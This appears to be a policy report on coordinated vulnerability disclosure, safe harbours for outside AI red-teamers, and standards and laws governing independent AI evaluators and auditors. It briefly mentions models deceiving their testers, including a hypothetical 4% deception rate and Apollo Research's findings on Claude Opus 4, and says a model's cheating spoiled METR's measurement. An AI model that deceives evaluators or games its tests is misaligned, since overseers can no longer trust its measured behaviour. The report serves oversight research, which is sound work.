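Researchers working without a contract who find a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit, usually tell the software's maker privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The main dispute is over who sets the publication date.

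Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade, its researchers let software makers choose when the details of a vulnerability would be published. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then adopted a deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes the details even if there is no fix.

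Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 faults (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. Project Zero published only 60 without a fix. It also reports that one maker's response became 40% faster over seven years. These figures come from the team that designed the policy, and some makers would probably have become faster anyway. But fixes had often taken half a year before the policy, so fixing 97% within about 100 days is a large improvement, and the deadline is a plausible cause of much of it.

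In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. Each notice names the maker and the product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert companies that build the faulty software into their own products and have to pass the fix on to users. Willis accepted that the notices might bring some makers unwelcome attention, but denied that they would help attackers, arguing that everyone already assumes complex software has faults.

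The announcements also produced a public record of how quickly each maker acts. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 46 reports from that year that were at least 90 days old. Makers had fixed 37 of the reported flaws in time and three late, and had not fixed the other six. Fifteen of the 37 timely fixes came between day 70 and day 90, which suggests that some makers schedule their fixes around the deadline.

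Five of the six overdue faults were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of these had been waiting since 17 March. Project Zero's researchers are Google employees, a closer tie than any evaluator in this report has to a developer. But anyone can check whether they give Google extra time, because they apply the same rule to every company and list every company's faults in the same table. Readers can't tell from the table whether the researchers search Google's products less thoroughly than other companies'.

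The page also listed 57 faults as closed, but it gave the date when the fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of them. For the other 46, outsiders know that the maker finished its work but not when users became safer.

### How long should the maker have?

AI has reopened the argument about deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every fault exactly 90 days after reporting it, with the period falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Previously, if the maker met the deadline, Project Zero waited a further 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. Silvanovich writes that this delay no longer protects users, because attackers can use AI to work out a fault from its fix almost at once. AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same fault.

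Under the new rule, the date also no longer depends on whether a fault was really fixed. Project Zero used to negotiate this with makers, sometimes several times for one report. It now finds several faults a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer keep up these negotiations. It will still say if it thinks a fault remains open.

Makers told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to attacks while companies were still learning to work faster. They also feared that staff would fix a minor fault that had a deadline before a serious one that had none, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat argued that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust (Fox, 2026).

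The record partly supports the makers' concern. Of the 46 older reports on Project Zero's page, makers fixed only 21 within 60 days and 15 within 30. If they got no faster, about two-thirds of such faults would become public before a fix existed under a 30-day rule. Makers would probably get faster with a shorter deadline, since many now seem to use most of the time they have, but nobody knows by how much.

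The case for shorter deadlines depends on how soon someone else would find the fault. If the chance of this is 2% a month, waiting 90 days instead of 30 raises the risk from 2% to about 6%, which may be worth accepting to get a sound fix. If the chance is 20% a month, the risk rises from 20% to about 49%, and keeping the fault secret is a poor defence.

Recent cases suggest such rediscovery is now a practical problem. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a fault in Linux called Dirty Frag. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days, but others found and published the same kind of fault within hours, before any distributor had a fix. Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that secrecy matters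 much less now that attackers can ask their own AI models to find faults.

Coordination can still work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical faults in PHP, a language many websites use. The security firm Wiz had found the same faults independently, but it reported them and helped prepare protections before the faults became public.

AI also weakens Project Zero's 2019 argument that publishing an unfixed fault did little harm because turning the report into a working attack took skill and money. If AI now makes that step easier and cheaper, publishing early is more dangerous as well as more urgent.

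AI developers set deadlines for other companies too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time makers get before it publishes a fault from 90 days to 30 for serious faults and 45 for others, starting with faults it reports in January 2027. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet published some serious faults that were already past its 90-day limit, and gave their makers 30 more days. Makers have less reason to hurry if they expect an extension. Project Zero says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it has granted only five exceptions in 12 years, and it records them publicly.

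OpenAI wants time to fix the problems outside assessors find before the assessors publish them. An evaluator could ask for a limit on that time, like the one Anthropic sets for others. If 30 days is enough for a volunteer who maintains free software to fix a serious fault, a company with thousands of staff should have trouble arguing that it needs longer.

### Testing AI without an invitation

People who test a released AI model on their own initiative do not need the developer to approve their reports, but most need an account with the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, such as getting a model past its safeguards. The companies could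 close the accounts of researchers who broke these terms, or sue them.

To the researchers' knowledge, four of the seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney) had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for such decisions, and the researchers found signs of an appeals process at only three of the companies.

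Some companies had already promised not to pursue people who looked for security faults, a protection known as a safe harbour. But these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins, not problems such as a model writing hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

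Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure rules, and would not be the sole judge of whether they acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

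One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. Deciding whether to block an account is harder because the company has to do it while the suspicious activity is going on. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, but it acknowledges that companies might choose only a few such partners and leave out their critics.

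The evidence that fear of suspension deters research is weaker than the evidence about the policies. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this research anyway. People who gave up out of fear are missing from the sample, so the problem could be larger than it looks, but nobody has measured it. The authors do this kind of testing and would benefit from the protection.

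More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated an earlier study's finding that none of seven companies fully protected outside testers. The earlier study looked at systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it is a poor guide to any one company's current terms.

Testers protected by a safe harbour still need to know where to send their reports. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies had built into their products. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, a scheme modelled on how software flaws are disclosed.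 It would include automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes about them. The dispute process matters more for AI than for other software because a developer may reply that the reported behaviour is not a flaw.

### When there is no patch

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that AI is harder to evaluate than ordinary software. Its behaviour varies from one run to the next, and the mechanism behind a harmful result is hard to find, which makes the result hard to fix. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software.

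Both can be right, because AI systems contain both kinds of flaw. A monitoring program that fails to record some of a model's actions has an ordinary bug. Its developer can fix the code, and a tester can then repeat the actions to see whether the program records them. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that ordinary good engineering would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

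By contrast, a single retest can't show whether retraining has reduced a model's tendency to deceive. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 4% of runs, and the developer retrains it. One honest run afterward would prove very little, since the old model was honest in 96% of runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1%, the testers would need about 300 runs without a deception.

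Even then, repeating the original test exactly, as Scarfone and colleagues would to verify a software fix, could mislead testers. The developer may have trained the model on those scenarios, or the model may recognise them. A convincing retest needs scenarios that the developer has not seen, but a better score might then mean only that these scenarios are easier. Testers can reduce this problem by writing all the scenarios at the start, choosing half at random for the original test and keeping the rest secret for the retest. They would also need to run the old model on the secret half.

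A status of "fixed" or "open" would also leave out too much, because retraining may help under some prompts and not others, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4. A fix-status table for AI would have to give the rates before and after the fix and the conditions under which each rate applied.

Deadlines also need to change. Security researchers keep a fault secret because its details would help an attacker, but an attacker could do almost nothing with the news that a model deceives its testers in 4% of runs. An evaluator could therefore publish that result after a short check for errors, without waiting for a fix that might never come. Only dangerous details, such as the wording of a prompt that gets a model to help make a weapon, would need to stay secret for longer.

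## What do standards and laws require evaluators to disclose?

Most evaluators still get their disclosure terms from a contract with one developer. A standard or law could set the same terms for all of them, but few exist and fewer are binding. Illinois is the only US state that requires regular independent audits of frontier developers, and the requirement starts in 2028.

### Six texts compared

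Evaluators wrote AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025), which sets minimum operating conditions for their work. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which auditors with deep access to private information would examine the whole company as well as its models. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

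*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) discusses independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes what developers do but sets no rules.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Of the six, only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is itself a law.

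| Text and status | Scope and limitations | Right to publish | Redactions | Conflicts of interest | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it (voluntary) | Versions tested, settings, length of access, and whether access was sufficient | Evaluator controls its analysis and public report | Evaluator states whether they materially affect its conclusions | Evaluator discloses funding, or the lack of it, and other conflicts | Developer can point out confidential information before publication |
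| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Scope, level of assurance and assumptions | Public gets a summary or redacted report | Board, executives and some regulators get the full report | Auditor must disclose financial relationships | Developer can correct factual errors |
| Frontier Model Forum (description of practice) | Openness about limitations and uncertainty | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
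| *Key Institutional Considerations* (proposal) | What the evaluator could not assess, and why | Every evaluation leads to a public statement | Different readers get different versions | People with shares in the company do not take part | Developer can respond, and open disputes stay on the record |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, linked to binding law) | Developer tells the EU's AI Office what access evaluators had | Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings | Public summary can omit sensitive material | Evaluators must be independent | Developer need not endorse the reports it passes on |
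| Illinois General Assembly (binding from 2028) | Method and the nature of the information reviewed | Developer must publish a redacted report | Developer describes and justifies them where secrecy allows | Report lists conflicts of everyone involved | Report explains any material breach and its rationale |

The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on four of the five points, and evaluators have since argued with developers about several of them. It recommends that developers share only the minimum information an assessor needs, whereas Brundage and colleagues want deep access to training processes, governance records and staff. As an industry body, the Forum has little reason to write rules that would bind its members. When a standard has no rule on publication, what an evaluator can publish depends on the contract.

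AEF-1 is more useful to readers on redactions. Under SecureBio's version of the standard, developers cannot remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. The evaluator must say whether redactions affect its conclusions, but does not have to say whether readers can still judge those conclusions. SecureBio goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

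*Key Institutional Considerations* has the best rule on missing information. It would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, much as a financial auditor can decline to give an opinion. Otherwise a developer could withhold the records that would reveal a problem and still pass because the evaluator had found nothing wrong. An arbitrator would make binding decisions on disputes over access.

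The EU Code expects developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators unless a model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception could matter a lot while so few qualified evaluators exist. Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows, but the public may see only the developer's summary.

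The European Commission can also evaluate models itself under the AI Act. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on draft rules that would define the Commission's access. The rules covered model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Under these rules, a government evaluator would have a legal right to roughly the access that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised in September.

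### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company.

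The paper recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. It calls for the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the companies' statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

METR's GPT-5 evaluation looks like AAL-1, since its conclusion depended on OpenAI's assurances about training. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic was probably closer to AAL-2, because its team interviewed staff and studied internal data, although it still had to trust Anthropic's benchmark scores. If each report had been labelled with its level, readers would have seen this difference at once.

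But readers cannot tell from an assurance level whether the test worked. If METR had published only an assurance level for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would not have known that cheating had spoiled METR's main measurement.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true.

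### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frontier AI. Those rules require a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model no later than its release.

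This is mainly an audit of whether the company follows its own procedures, so a clean result would not mean that its models are safe. Each company defines its own risk thresholds, and a company could pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework. The METR reviews described earlier instead assess whether the company's argument about risk is sound.

The auditor may still have to judge some claims about risk, because the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about risk. The Act entitles auditors to see unredacted versions of published documents, so an auditor could, for example, compare the public and private wording of Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Deciding whether the public wording was misleading would be harder, because the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

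The auditor's report must name the people involved, describe the method and the kinds of information they reviewed, and list any conflicts of interest. The audit clause does not require the auditor to list anything it requested but did not receive. The developer can make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and impose confidentiality. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell the public that the developer refused its requests.

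A developer can pay its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act does not define. Lawyers could argue, for example, about whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty as Anthropic's auditor. The audit clause also sets no cooling-off period, so an auditor's employee could negotiate a job with the developer as long as the report disclosed it.

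The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a high-level summary on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify its redactions, but it doesn't have to say whether the auditor's conclusions depended on what it removed. The developer presumably also writes the summary, though readers can compare it with the redacted report.

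Cooley writes that the developer must also give the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but under the Act they get only the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court could still demand it.

By contrast, some information goes only to the agency. Developers must send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Act exempts these summaries from freedom of information requests.

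### Other laws and bills

The table draws on *Key Institutional Considerations* for every entry except the SAFE AI Act.

| Law or bill | Status | Main provision on evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs, but developers do not have to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
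| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, whose approval can support a company's defence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | A voluntary licence that the state can withdraw |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI licenses |
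| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026, since revised | In the July version, assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of the state laws in this table requires a developer to have its models assessed, so none guarantees the public a result. California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mostly governs who can use the title IVO. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version that covered two kinds of audit. One checked whether a system complied with state law, the other assessed it against an advanced safety standard, and a company could pass the first but fail the second.

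The federal proposals would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A company would find it harder to remove government evaluators than to remove METR. But placing government evaluators inside a company would not by itself inform the public, so the rules on publication would matter as much as the access.

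A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff and methods. A separate body would license each IVO for particular kinds of work, inspect a sample of its reports, and suspend or withdraw the licence for poor work. Readers who cannot see the evidence behind a report would then have some reason to trust the IVO that wrote it. Without licensing, a developer could hire a firm that knows little about frontier models, and few readers could tell the firm's report from a good one.

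A licensing body needs criteria for good work, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet created these or the institutions to accredit AI evaluators. METR's usual measurement stopped working on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a licence that tied evaluators to an approved method could have made it harder for them to try another. The paper proposes that licensing bodies start with what they can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and require validated methods only once such methods exist.

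Licensing could also shrink a field that is already small. The paper warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators share friends and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. If those evaluators helped write the licensing requirements, their critics might struggle to qualify. California's registry is an easier first step because it can show who is doing audits without anyone having to decide whose methods are right.

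### Who should choose and pay?

Under the pooled system in *Key Institutional Considerations*, a law would make developers pay into a fund in advance. An administrator, advised by a committee, would choose an evaluator for each job and pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

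Choosing the evaluator may matter more than paying it. Suppose three evaluators would catch a serious flaw 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the developer knows which is which and wants the most lenient. The chance that the flaw comes to light is:

| | Developer chooses | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| All three can work | 30% | 60% |
| Licensing excludes the weakest | 60% | 75% |

In this invented case, licensing alone and random assignment alone do equally well, and the two together do best. But if the licensing body excluded the strictest evaluator by mistake, a randomly assigned evaluator would catch the flaw only 45% of the time, which is worse than having no licences.

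The paper offers two American precedents for its fund, but neither shows that a fund can assign evaluators well. Public companies pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but they still pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews but still run their own trials. These cases show only that a legislature can make an industry pay for its own supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer model, since it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. A regulator with that power would not need a fund to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

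Direct payment already works, and it keeps pace with the industry. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to the paper, and a committee comparing bids could easily take longer than that to appoint an evaluator. A fund could also come under political pressure, and an evaluator that its administrator disliked would have no other source of funding.

Illinois has chosen to have developers pay their auditors directly. Its ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest abuse, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as its model and argues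 for creating trusted institutions before a disaster forces action.

### Who should see the report?

Companies may tell auditors more if fewer people will read the audit report. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court. A company that takes this advice may tell its auditors less. Brundage and colleagues add that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so a full report to a board or regulator may do more good than a less detailed public one.

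A confidential report helps only if the people who receive it act on it. Policymakers almost never took binding action on the published findings in the Belfer Center's study, and an official who ignores a secret report faces even less pressure. Other researchers can't correct mistakes in a report they haven't seen, and customers can't consider its findings when they choose a model.

Most of the proposals would give different readers different versions of a report, but they vary in how much they would give the public. Illinois will give the public a redacted version of the whole report, considerably more than the short public statement in *Key Institutional Considerations*. Its regulators will get only the same redacted version.

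If Anthropic had redacted an Illinois audit as heavily as it did METR's November assessment, the state's attorney general would have been in the same position as the British committee that asked for the full text. Illinois could fix this by having the unredacted report sent to its regulators. The Act already exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, which addresses one of the main objections to giving them one.
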